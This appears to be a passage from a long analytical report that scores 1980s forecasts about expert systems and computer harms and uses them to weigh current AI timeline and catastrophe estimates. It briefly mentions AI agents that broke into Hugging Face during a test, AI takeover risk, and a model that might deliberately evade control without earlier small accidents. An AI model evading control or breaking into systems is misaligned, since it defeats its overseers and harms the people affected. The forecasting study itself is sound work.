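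Some writers in the 1980s came close to the subject of emotional dependence on chatbots, which the 2026 edition discusses under human autonomy. Richard Thomas found a "revealing discussion on psychotherapy" in the British book, and Tebbutt imagined a Macintosh becoming its owner's "counsellor and confidant". Neither reviewer mentions a warning that people might become attached to such a program. Evidence was already available, because Joseph Weizenbaum had described in 1976 how people confided in ELIZA, his simple imitation of a psychotherapist. His secretary, who knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

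Misaligned goals are a similar case. Rosenberg summarised science fiction stories in which computers ordered to protect people obey so literally that life loses all its challenge. He found the theme interesting but did not treat it as a forecast. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had treated it as one in 1960, when he warned that people must be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. The assessors could therefore have considered this danger, but there is no known passage about it in their reports.

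The failure to warn about bias is the hardest to excuse. Warning about it required no new technology or speculation, because a public body had already investigated a real program and published its rules.

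## The overall score, beside other scored forecasts

Of the claims that have a verdict, 28 date from 1983 to 1990. Most are warnings from the assessors, but the total also includes DARPA's three forecasts and the market researchers' expectation that expert systems would be widely used. It leaves out the four claims by Goebel and colleagues, who published in 1992, and the dollar forecasts, because nobody seems to know what the market was worth. Nor does it cover warnings about lost jobs and skills, which is a serious gap, because Frederichs and Rader repeatedly found unemployed experts among the topics in the assessments.

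In each cell, the number before the slash is for the end of 2000 (or the claim's own date) and the one after is for December 2026.

| Subject | Claims | Came true as described | Came true later or through another technology | Did not come true | Untested | Too vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread and progress of expert systems | 4 | 3 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Liability | 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
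| Machines acting without a human decision | 11 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Computer trading | 8 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 5 | 4 / 2 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Misplaced trust and unfair decisions | 4 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| All | 28 | 6 / 6 | 3 / 14 | 8 / 5 | 9 / 1 | 2 / 2 |

Between 21 and 80 per cent of the predictions came true, depending on what counts as a success and which predictions are included.

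| Rule | End of 2000 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testable claims only; late or indirect fulfilment counts | 9 of 17 (53%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Testable claims only; late or indirect fulfilment does not count | 6 of 17 (35%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Vague and untested claims are failures; late or indirect fulfilment counts | 9 of 28 (32%) | 20 of 28 (71%) |
| Vague and untested claims are failures; late or indirect fulfilment does not count | 6 of 28 (21%) | 6 of 28 (21%) |

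The share in the second row drops from 35 to 24 per cent because of the definitions. A claim counts as coming true "as described" only if it does so by the end of 2000 or by its own date, so a claim that became testable later can lower this share but cannot raise it.

The top row is the fairest because predictions whose conditions never arose do not count against the forecaster. But 80 per cent is generous, because several warnings needed only one clear case, such as the Cruise taxi in San Francisco, and the missile strike at Dhahran accounts for two successes. OTA's warning about volatile markets also described something already happening. With 25 testable claims, each verdict is worth four percentage points, so a scorer who disagreed about three of them could move the result to 68 or 92 per cent.

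### How long the harms took

Sixteen of the 20 fulfilled claims have a dated first case. Their median lag is 21.5 years, but seven came true within six years and the other nine took between 21 and 34. Most of the quick ones involved ordinary software or weapons already in service. Most of the slow ones had to wait for fast electronic markets or for programs that learn from examples.

Because the median sits at the edge of this gap, it changes easily. The four claims about the spread and progress of expert systems have no exact date. If OTA's three claims get a lag of eight years (from 1985 to the German survey of 1993) and the claim about wide use gets one of 41 years, the median falls to 14.5 years. If the five failed claims and the one untested claim are instead added to the original sixteen as waits that are still running, the median rises to 26.5 years.

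### Warnings, promises and doubts

Nineteen of the claims are warnings of something undesirable, and the other nine are forecasts of what the technology or the markets would do. By the end of 2000, seven of the eight testable warnings had come true, but only two of the nine other forecasts had. By December 2026, 13 of the 16 testable warnings and seven of the nine other forecasts had come true, so the two rates were almost equal.

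This looks like the opposite of what Wise (1976) found in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, which compared American predictions with what happened. Predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than those about the technology itself. The 1980s warnings probably have a better record because of how they were scored. When expert systems failed to spread, a warning about them was marked "untested" and left out of the count, whereas a forecast that something would be built or adopted was counted as a failure. A warning is also easier to confirm than a forecast of a new way of trading, because a single accident can be enough.

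The warnings that did not come true were among the most alarming: machines launching nuclear weapons, programs taking over in reactor emergencies, and trading computers crashing the whole market. The assessors were better at predicting the kinds of harm than its scale.

Promoters did worse than assessors and critics at first. Only one of the four forecasts by DARPA and the market researchers had come true by its date or the end of 2000, compared with eight of the 13 testable claims by everyone else. By 2026 the figures were three of four and 17 of 21, which is not a meaningful difference given how few claims the promoters made.

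Where the two sides disagreed, the doubters did better on two of the three questions that events have settled. INPUT expected the market to grow by half every year, while OTA correctly expected only gradual progress. OTA was also right to doubt DARPA's timetable for the unmanned vehicle, but DARPA was right about battle management, which OTA had doubted. The doubters' dispute with the missile-defence officials over software is still open. The British working party mostly sided with the believers on whether the technology would work, and five of its 11 claims were untested at the end of 2000.

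### Other collections of old forecasts

In 1967 the strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely before 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and about 45 per cent passed. Among forecasts about computers and communication, about 80 per cent passed. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, rejects a milder reading of this remark because the book has a second list of "less likely" innovations with odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83 per cent, so those on the main list must have seemed even more likely to them. On that reading, Kahn and Wiener were greatly overconfident.

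Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents on subjects such as population, energy and technology. A forecast passed if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's time horizon, or within any range of dates the forecast gave. Of the 435, 152 passed, or 35 per cent. Mullins estimated that random guesses would score 21 per cent and concluded that every forecasting method beat them. The statistical test does not support that conclusion, because it could show only that a method was worse than guessing. Forecasts based on expert opinion scored 17 per cent, which is below the estimate for random guesses.

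Mullins's figures also distinguish events that happened at some time from those that happened on time. With 12 extreme cases removed, 236 of 423 forecast events (56 per cent) had happened at some time, but only 36 per cent had happened on time. The 1980s collection has just four claims with their own dates, three from DARPA and one from OTA on Globex. Three of the four eventually came true, one of them on time. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) found that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The 1980s assessors relied almost entirely on expert judgement, so it is not surprising that they were weak on dates.

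Kott and Perconti got much higher figures for 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020. The average score was 76 per cent. It rose to 81 per cent when forecasts that were at least half right counted as correct, and to 89 per cent when forecasts only had to point to a promising line of research. Forecasts about information (sensors, electronic warfare, command) averaged 87 per cent, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 65 per cent. The main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that the scoring does not penalise forecasters for technologies nobody predicted. The 1980s tally has the same defect, and bias is the clearest example of what it leaves out.

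Karnofsky's *The track record of futurists seems fine* reports how the research firm Arb scored predictions from the nonfiction of three science fiction writers. Isaac Asimov got 23 of 52 resolved predictions right (44 per cent), Arthur C. Clarke 129 of 277 (47 per cent) and Robert Heinlein 19 of 60 (32 per cent). Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty by how far it departed from what people expected at the time. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the difficult predictions than on the rest, but Heinlein got one of 17 right. These ratings are the study's best feature, but they are also a weak point because the raters had to guess decades later what had once seemed obvious. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

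Only the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasters stated probabilities. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons or see their borders change within 5, 10 and 25 years. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. On borders, the specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092). When specialists put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others.

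These scores look excellent partly because the events were rare. Over 25 years, 37 of the 42 nuclear questions had the answer "no", so anyone who always said no would have been right 88 per cent of the time. The groups were also small, and Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance of being right.

| Scoring | Sample | Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
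| 1980s claims about expert systems and computers | 28 claims, 1983–1990 | One scorer, five verdicts | 53% of testable claims by 2000, 80% by 2026 | The scorer knew the outcomes |
| Albright | 100 innovations, 1967 | Eight judges, five-point scale | About 45% | Vague wording and no baseline |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts from 16 documents | Event within 30% of the horizon | 35% | More than 300 other forecasts could not be verified |
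| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts, 1990s | Ten army scientists | 76–89% | No penalty for missed technologies |
| *The track record of futurists seems fine* | 389 resolved predictions by three writers | Right, wrong or ambiguous | 32–47% for each writer | Filled-in dates and difficulty judged in hindsight |
| Tetlock and colleagues | 82 questions, 1988 and 1997 | Brier score | 0.03–0.10 on average | Small groups and rare events |

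### Why the percentages are not a league table

The 1980s assessors' score of 80 per cent does not show that they were nearly twice as good as Clarke, because scores can vary with the scorer and, even under the same rule, with the collection of forecasts. Mullins passed 12 of 32 forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book, or 38 per cent, while Albright's judges passed 45 per cent of their own list from it. Fye and colleagues also used the 30 per cent rule, and only 14 per cent of the long-range technology forecasts they scored passed.

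A forecast's score depends heavily on what must happen for it to count as correct. Kott and Perconti required the technology to exist anywhere in the world as a working prototype that had passed its tests, a product on sale, or an experimental system in use. Expert systems met that standard in the early 1980s, but the forecast that most people in a profession would use one failed.

The time allowed matters as well. Tetlock and colleagues give the formula for a risk that builds up over the years. If an event has the same chance f each year, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

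P = 1 − (1 − f)^T.

Suppose a harm has a 3 per cent chance of occurring in any year. A warning about it has a 26 per cent chance of coming true within ten years and a 67 per cent chance within 36, even though the forecaster's knowledge is the same. Some of the rise in the 1980s tally from 53 to 80 per cent is probably due just to the longer wait.

Even when forecasts are scored by the same rules, readers can learn little from a hit rate unless they know how hard the questions were. A forecaster can get nearly everything right by predicting that very unlikely events, such as Iceland building a nuclear bomb, will not happen.

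### Forecasts about modern AI

The 1980s forecasts erred mostly by expecting things too soon. Eight claims had failed by the end of 2000 or the date they gave, and five of those later came true. Not all forecasts err this way. Mullins found that events were as likely to come early as late, and recent forecasts of what AI would be able to do have more often expected progress too late.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a 169-person tournament on risks to humanity. Some participants were specialists and others were "superforecasters", people with proven records in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers. Specialists and superforecasters did about equally well on those 38, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy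 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* names three tests on which this happened: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuaLITY (questions about long texts). Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives the average probability for the AI results that did occur as 9.7 per cent among superforecasters and 24.6 per cent among specialists. A single forecast of 9.7 per cent for something that happens has a squared error of 0.82, and one of 24.6 per cent has 0.57, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent. But the questions that have come due cover three years at most, so they do not show who is right about the tournament's main subject, the risks over the rest of the century.

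Shorter-range forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey respondents' median predictions of AI test scores by the end of 2025 with the actual results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40 per cent and the result 40.7. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result 72.6, and on the cybersecurity test Cybench they were 62 and 82. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the respondents also underestimated the growth in AI companies' revenue but overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

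The institute also runs a panel that answers new questions every few months. In *Wave 2* (2025), for example, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. Most of the panel's questions are not yet due.

*AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of recent years, erred the other way. Published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, it describes how AI might overtake human researchers within about two years. In early 2026 the project graded the part about 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at roughly two thirds of the scenario's pace. The project was grading its own scenario, and the grade covered less than one year of it.

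## What the record can add to today's AI risk forecasts

### What forecasters expect AI to be able to do

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was at about two thirds of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75 per cent in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). By November, the project thought that one central part of the scenario, AI speeding up research, was ahead of schedule.

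The evidence came from the evaluator METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They had expected that level about five months later in the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent.

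They now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts change quickly. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's most bullish forecaster, moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August he still gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

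Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether AI can keep improving AI with a fixed stock of computer chips and data, fitting ten years of progress into perhaps six months. In their debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil's view has also changed since a 2025 interview with Patel, when Erdil thought human-level AI was about three decades away.

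Superforecasters are even more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that they gave artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people in all areas) an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, with 2047 as the median year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50 per cent and points out that people use "timelines" for different events. They may mean the date when AI gains an ability, when it changes the physical world, when human decisions no longer matter, or when everyone is dead. All the forecasts so far are about abilities.

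### How much harm they expect

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel about harm from AI. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the panel's answers with those of four leading AI models. The models' median was higher than the experts', but the individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent.

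In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds and showed them one another's reasons between rounds. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The study counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion of losses, for example, as a catastrophe.

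Other estimates are about losing control of the future altogether. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers to 241 language models. The middle 90 per cent of the researchers' answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent, while the models' answers clustered around 10 per cent. Kauk doubts that the models' figure is independent, since it probably reflects published surveys.

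Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the most urgent estimate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

| Forecasters | Event | By | Probability |
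|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| Four AI models, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |
| The institute's panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
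| 272 experts, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (Kauk) | Extinction or permanent loss of power | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 241 language models, 2026 (Kauk) | The same | No date | Median 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 (Constantin) | AI takeover | Within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% |

These estimates do not fit together well. Experts on the institute's panel thought that if the smaller event happened at all by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance of its happening by 2031. Multiplying by their 62 per cent gives about 16 per cent by 2031. The experts in the other study gave 21.5 per cent by 2030 to a single risk, with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. If all 18 of their larger risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least

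1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85 per cent.

The risks overlap, so the true implied figure is lower. The experts could also count harms not measured in deaths or money, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues present the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up one number for the probability of doom. A single number isn't enough, because two people who both answer "10 per cent" may be thinking of different disasters in different decades.

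### A first estimate from the 1980s tally

In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how to estimate the chance of an event from a short record. Suppose that warnings of some kind come true at an unknown rate r, and that before looking at any cases you consider every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. If s out of n warnings then come true, the weight of each possible rate is proportional to

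r^s × (1 − r)^(n − s),

and the average rate, using those weights, is

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

This formula, the rule of succession, has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no cases, it gives one half, and after one success it gives two thirds instead of certainty.

By December 2026, 20 of the 25 testable claims from the 1980s had come true, counting those that came true late or through another technology. Laplace's rule of succession gives another claim of the same kind a 78 per cent (21/27) chance of coming true, with a central 95 per cent interval of 61 to 91 per cent.

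That interval is too narrow because the rule treats the 25 claims as independent. One missile strike at Dhahran decided two of them, and the spread of fast electronic trading made several others testable at once. A crude correction is to treat each of the five subjects in the tally as a single mechanism and count it as one case. The scorer then has to decide whether a subject counts as a success when most of its testable claims came true or only when all of them did. The first standard gives five successes and the second gives three, because some claims about autonomous machines and trading failed.

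| Way of counting | Successes | Estimate | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim is a case | 20 of 25 | 78% | 61–91% | 30 points |
| Each subject is a case and succeeds if most of its claims came true | 5 of 5 | 86% | 54–100% | 46 points |
| Each subject is a case and succeeds only if all its claims came true | 3 of 5 | 57% | 22–88% | 66 points |

Even five may be too many, because the same advances in computing contributed to several of the subjects. But the correction also discards information, since a gun that fires at a cloud of metal strips and a taxi that drags a pedestrian are not really the same case. The right figure is probably between those in the first and last rows.

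The 78 per cent is not the probability of any event in the table of current forecasts. Many of the old claims needed only one clear case in up to four decades to come true, and that case could involve a technology their authors had never heard of. A forecaster could reasonably start from the figure when judging a similar warning today, such as that a new kind of AI agent will at some point cause a fatal accident, but it would be absurd to start from it when estimating the chance of an AI takeover next year.

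### Separating adoption from harm

Expert systems could not do much harm while so few people used them. A forecast of harm by some date T therefore has two parts:

P(harm by T) = P(wide use by T) × P(harm by T given wide use).

This ignores harm without wide use, which was a tolerable simplification for a program that gave advice to doctors.

By the end of 2000, seven of the 19 warnings in the tally had come true and one had failed. Nine were untested because their premise had not been met, and two were too vague to score. Applied to the eight tested warnings, the rule of succession gives a probability of 8/10, or 80 per cent, that another warning will come true if its premise holds. Counting the untested and vague warnings as failures would lower the estimate to 8/21, or 38 per cent.

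Now suppose that the analyst has to judge a warning about a new technology with a 90 per cent chance of wide use. The overall record suggests 38 per cent. The split gives

0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent.

Between 2000 and December 2026, eight of the nine untested warnings became testable, and six of those came true. That rate, 75 per cent, is close to the analyst's 80 per cent and about twice the 38 per cent. The 38 per cent figure mostly reflected the technology's slow arrival and was a poor guide to what would happen once it arrived. Eight cases is a small sample, however, and some of the warnings' premises concerned a war or a type of market rather than wide use of the technology.

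Some current forecasts already have this structure. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to suppose either that AI remains a capable assistant or that by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Their median probability of a catastrophe by 2050 was 1 per cent in the slow case and 5 per cent in the fast one. Somebody who gives the fast case a 20 per cent chance, and the slow case the rest, would arrive at

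0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 per cent.

Raising the chance of the fast case to 60 per cent raises the risk to 3.4 per cent. So if Erdil and Kokotajlo both accepted the median expert's view of the danger, their disagreement about speed would less than double the risk. Kokotajlo's overall estimate is far higher because he expects people to lose control of AI unless the companies slow down substantially. In their debate, the two also disagreed about how future AIs would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that today's AIs are mostly pleasant. These questions concern the probability of harm once the ability exists, and forecasts of ability cannot settle them.

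A model may also be able to do a job years before many employers adopt it for that work. On adoption, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert expected AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030.

For modern AI, the simplification in the equation is dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer was involved. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduces Christiano's argument that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to control. A full version of the split therefore needs a second term:

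P(harm) = P(wide use) × P(harm given wide use) + P(no wide use) × P(harm given no wide use).

The 1980s record is nearly silent on the second term, because an expert system that nobody used could only sit on a disk.

### Do past alarms justify a discount?

Only three of the 16 warnings from the 1980s that events have tested turned out to be false, so the record does not support discounting new warnings in general, as people who have lived through several technology scares may want to do. Discounting warnings of the largest disasters is easier to defend, because the three false ones concerned nuclear launch, reactor emergencies and the collapse of a whole market. Based on those three alone, the rule of succession gives a 20 per cent chance that the next such warning will prove true, with an interval from 0.6 to 60 per cent.

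That interval is wide enough to include both Erdil's and Kokotajlo's views on almost any question. The 20 per cent estimate is also biased downwards, because anyone who groups these three warnings already knows they failed.

Three failed alarms are too few to justify discounting today's forecasts by much. Predicted disasters sometimes don't happen because people act on the warnings, but there is no known evidence that the assessments prevented any of these three.

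In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different reason for calm. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and laws can change, and it is especially slow where mistakes can do serious harm. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to benefit fully from electric power because they had to reorganise their buildings and their work around it. On this view, even a sudden jump in what AI can do would leave society time to react.

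Parts of the 1980s record fit this well. Chicago's exchanges, for instance, kept their trading pits long after electronic systems could have replaced them. Expert systems fit less well, since they stayed rare largely because they were narrow and hard to maintain, rather than because customers were slow to adopt them.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that today's models have not automated office work because they lack basic abilities to learn. If that is the main obstacle, adoption could speed up abruptly once a model learns on the job as an employee does, but it will not if the main obstacle is how slowly organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor probably have the stronger argument for hospitals and courts, where someone must approve each change. Their argument is much weaker for AI research inside an AI company, which has strong reasons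 to adopt its own product immediately, and for the harm an agent can do while its developers are still testing it.

### Early, or simply wrong?

Five of the eight claims that had failed by 2000 later came true, as did six of the nine that were still untested then, so defenders could argue that the assessors were early rather than wrong.

This judgement is fair to their understanding but too kind to their forecasts, because a warning without a date can always be called early rather than wrong. Timing also affects what a government should do. A detailed law on expert systems, passed in 1990, would have required developers to document their systems' rules and their interviews with specialists. Those requirements would have been useless for neural networks, which are built without either. But a law that classified software as a product would have been as useful in 2024 as in 1990.

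An early warning is most useful when the response does not depend on how the technology works. The AI Futures Project gives a reason to prefer such responses today, since within ten months it went from judging events to be well behind the scenario to judging them partly ahead of it. Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion, rejecting both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

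### The wrong reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting frequency. Critics can object that expert systems and today's AI belong in different reference classes. Expert systems followed written rules in a narrow field, and few people used them. Current models learn from examples, handle almost any subject and have hundreds of millions of users.

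The choice of which past forecasts to compare against can reverse the correction. Forecasters in the 1980s mostly expected things too soon, which suggests moving the AI Futures Project's dates later, but forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, which suggests moving them earlier. The 2022 forecasts are the better guide to what AI will be able to do, because they were about the same kind of program. But they cover only a few years and give no information about slow adoption.

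The rule of succession is just as sensitive. If the record starts in 1956, when researchers first met under the name "artificial intelligence", there have been 70 years without an AI takeover, and the rule gives a takeover in the next year a probability of 1/72, or 1.4 per cent. If it starts with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, there have been four years, and the rule gives 1/6, or 17 per cent. The first result is close to the lower number in Christiano's comparison, and the second is well above the higher one. The entire difference comes from the choice of starting date.

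It is better to choose a reference class for each mechanism than for the technology as a whole. Misplaced trust depends mainly on how people behave, and the officers of the *Royal Majesty* behaved much like the doctors who later followed errors planted in ChatGPT's advice. How hard it is to find out who caused some damage depends on how many firms took part. The 1980s are a reasonable reference class for warnings about these two problems, despite the change in technology, but a poor one for warnings about agents that pursue goals nobody gave them, because the programs assessed then had no comparable ability.

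### From accidents to extinction

Society recovered from every harm in the tally. Another firm bought Knight Capital after it collapsed, and the Australian government paid compensation for Robodebt. Human extinction would be irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), that extinction by AI has no reference class. The lack of extinctions in the record also doesn't show that the risk was small, because nobody would be left to read a record that included one.

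Waiting for more evidence does not help much. Suppose that one forecaster puts the chance of a takeover at 10 per cent every year and another at 1 per cent. After a year without one, the evidence favours the second forecaster by

0.99/0.90 = 1.1 to 1.

A reader who began undecided would now give the second forecaster a 52 per cent chance of being right. Twenty-five consecutive years without a takeover would favour the lower forecast by ten to one. A takeover would immediately favour the higher forecast by the same ratio, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

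The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a study in which people worried about AI debated sceptics. The two groups' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart, and neither group moved much towards the other. They looked for questions that would be answered soon and might change their minds, but one of the best they found would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

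The institute's 2022 tournament shows the same difficulty. Hadshar reports that the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13 per cent among superforecasters and 12 per cent among experts. For extinction, the medians were 0.38 per cent and 3 per cent respectively. The two groups have been about equally accurate on the questions resolved so far. That leaves no reason to prefer either group's long-range estimates, and averaging them would hide the disagreement.

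Smaller harms can still provide partial evidence. The current estimate most like the old warnings is the panel's forecast of an event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, because a single accident would fulfil it. The experts thought that if such an event happened by 2050, it was equally likely to come before or after the end of 2035, which puts the chance by the end of 2035 at about 31 per cent. Several such accidents before 2030 would be evidence that AI systems fail more often than the experts thought, and should probably raise estimates of worse failures too. How much depends on whether a takeover would be a larger version of the same accident, since a model that deliberately evades control may cause no small accidents first.

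*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) notes that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. To set a price, an insurer must specify an event, a loss and a period of time, so the result would at least be more specific than most estimates of doom. The exercise could not cover human extinction, because there would be no insurers left to pay claims.

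### How to write a forecast that somebody can score

**Forecasts should include a date.** Most of the 1980s warnings had none, and some current forecasts still leave it out. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites the researcher Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about a 50 per cent chance of human extinction, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years unless there is regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Williams's estimate is more extreme, but because it has a time limit, events by 2029 can count as evidence against it.

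**A forecast should state its premise and use the same one throughout.** Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and about a 10 per cent chance of a takeover. If a takeover requires superintelligence, dividing the second figure by the first gives a 30 per cent chance of takeover once superintelligence exists. That result is unreliable because the two figures describe different futures. For the first, Christiano assumed that the industry does not slow down. He apparently did not assume this for the second, because he said that the risk would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the chance of disaster at full speed as 50 per cent.

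Forecasters also need to specify how large a departure would violate a premise. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If one laboratory pauses for three months in 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appears, people will disagree about whether the forecast failed or was never tested.

Forecasts should give adoption and harm separate probabilities. With a single figure for both, such as the analyst's 38 per cent, a scorer cannot tell which part went wrong. If harm could occur before anyone adopts the system, that harm needs a third probability.

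**Forecasts should name in advance the measures that would prevent the harm.** A forecaster who does this cannot later credit any convenient law for a disaster that did not occur. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, the number of risks with more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five when experts assumed practical precautions, so the choice of precautions may matter more than most other assumptions. The forecast's wording also has to be exact. The institute's panel gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the models had already been released.

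An invented forecast about programs that prescribe drugs in hospitals shows the result:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Harm | One fault in such a program kills at least 50 patients in Britain |
| Date | 31 December 2035 |
| Premise | At least a quarter of British hospitals let the program prescribe without a doctor's approval |
| Chance that the premise holds | 40% |
| Chance of the harm if it does | 10% |
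| Chance of the harm if it does not | 1% |
| Preventive measure | A legal requirement for a separate program that blocks dangerous doses |
| Chance of the harm if the premise holds and the measure is in force throughout | 3% |

The overall probability is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 per cent. Suppose that by the end of 2035 half of British hospitals use such programs, Parliament has not passed the law, and no fault has killed 50 patients. The forecaster's squared error is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 on adoption and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 on harm. The large mistake was about how quickly hospitals would adopt the programs, and the forecaster has no reason yet to be much less worried about them.
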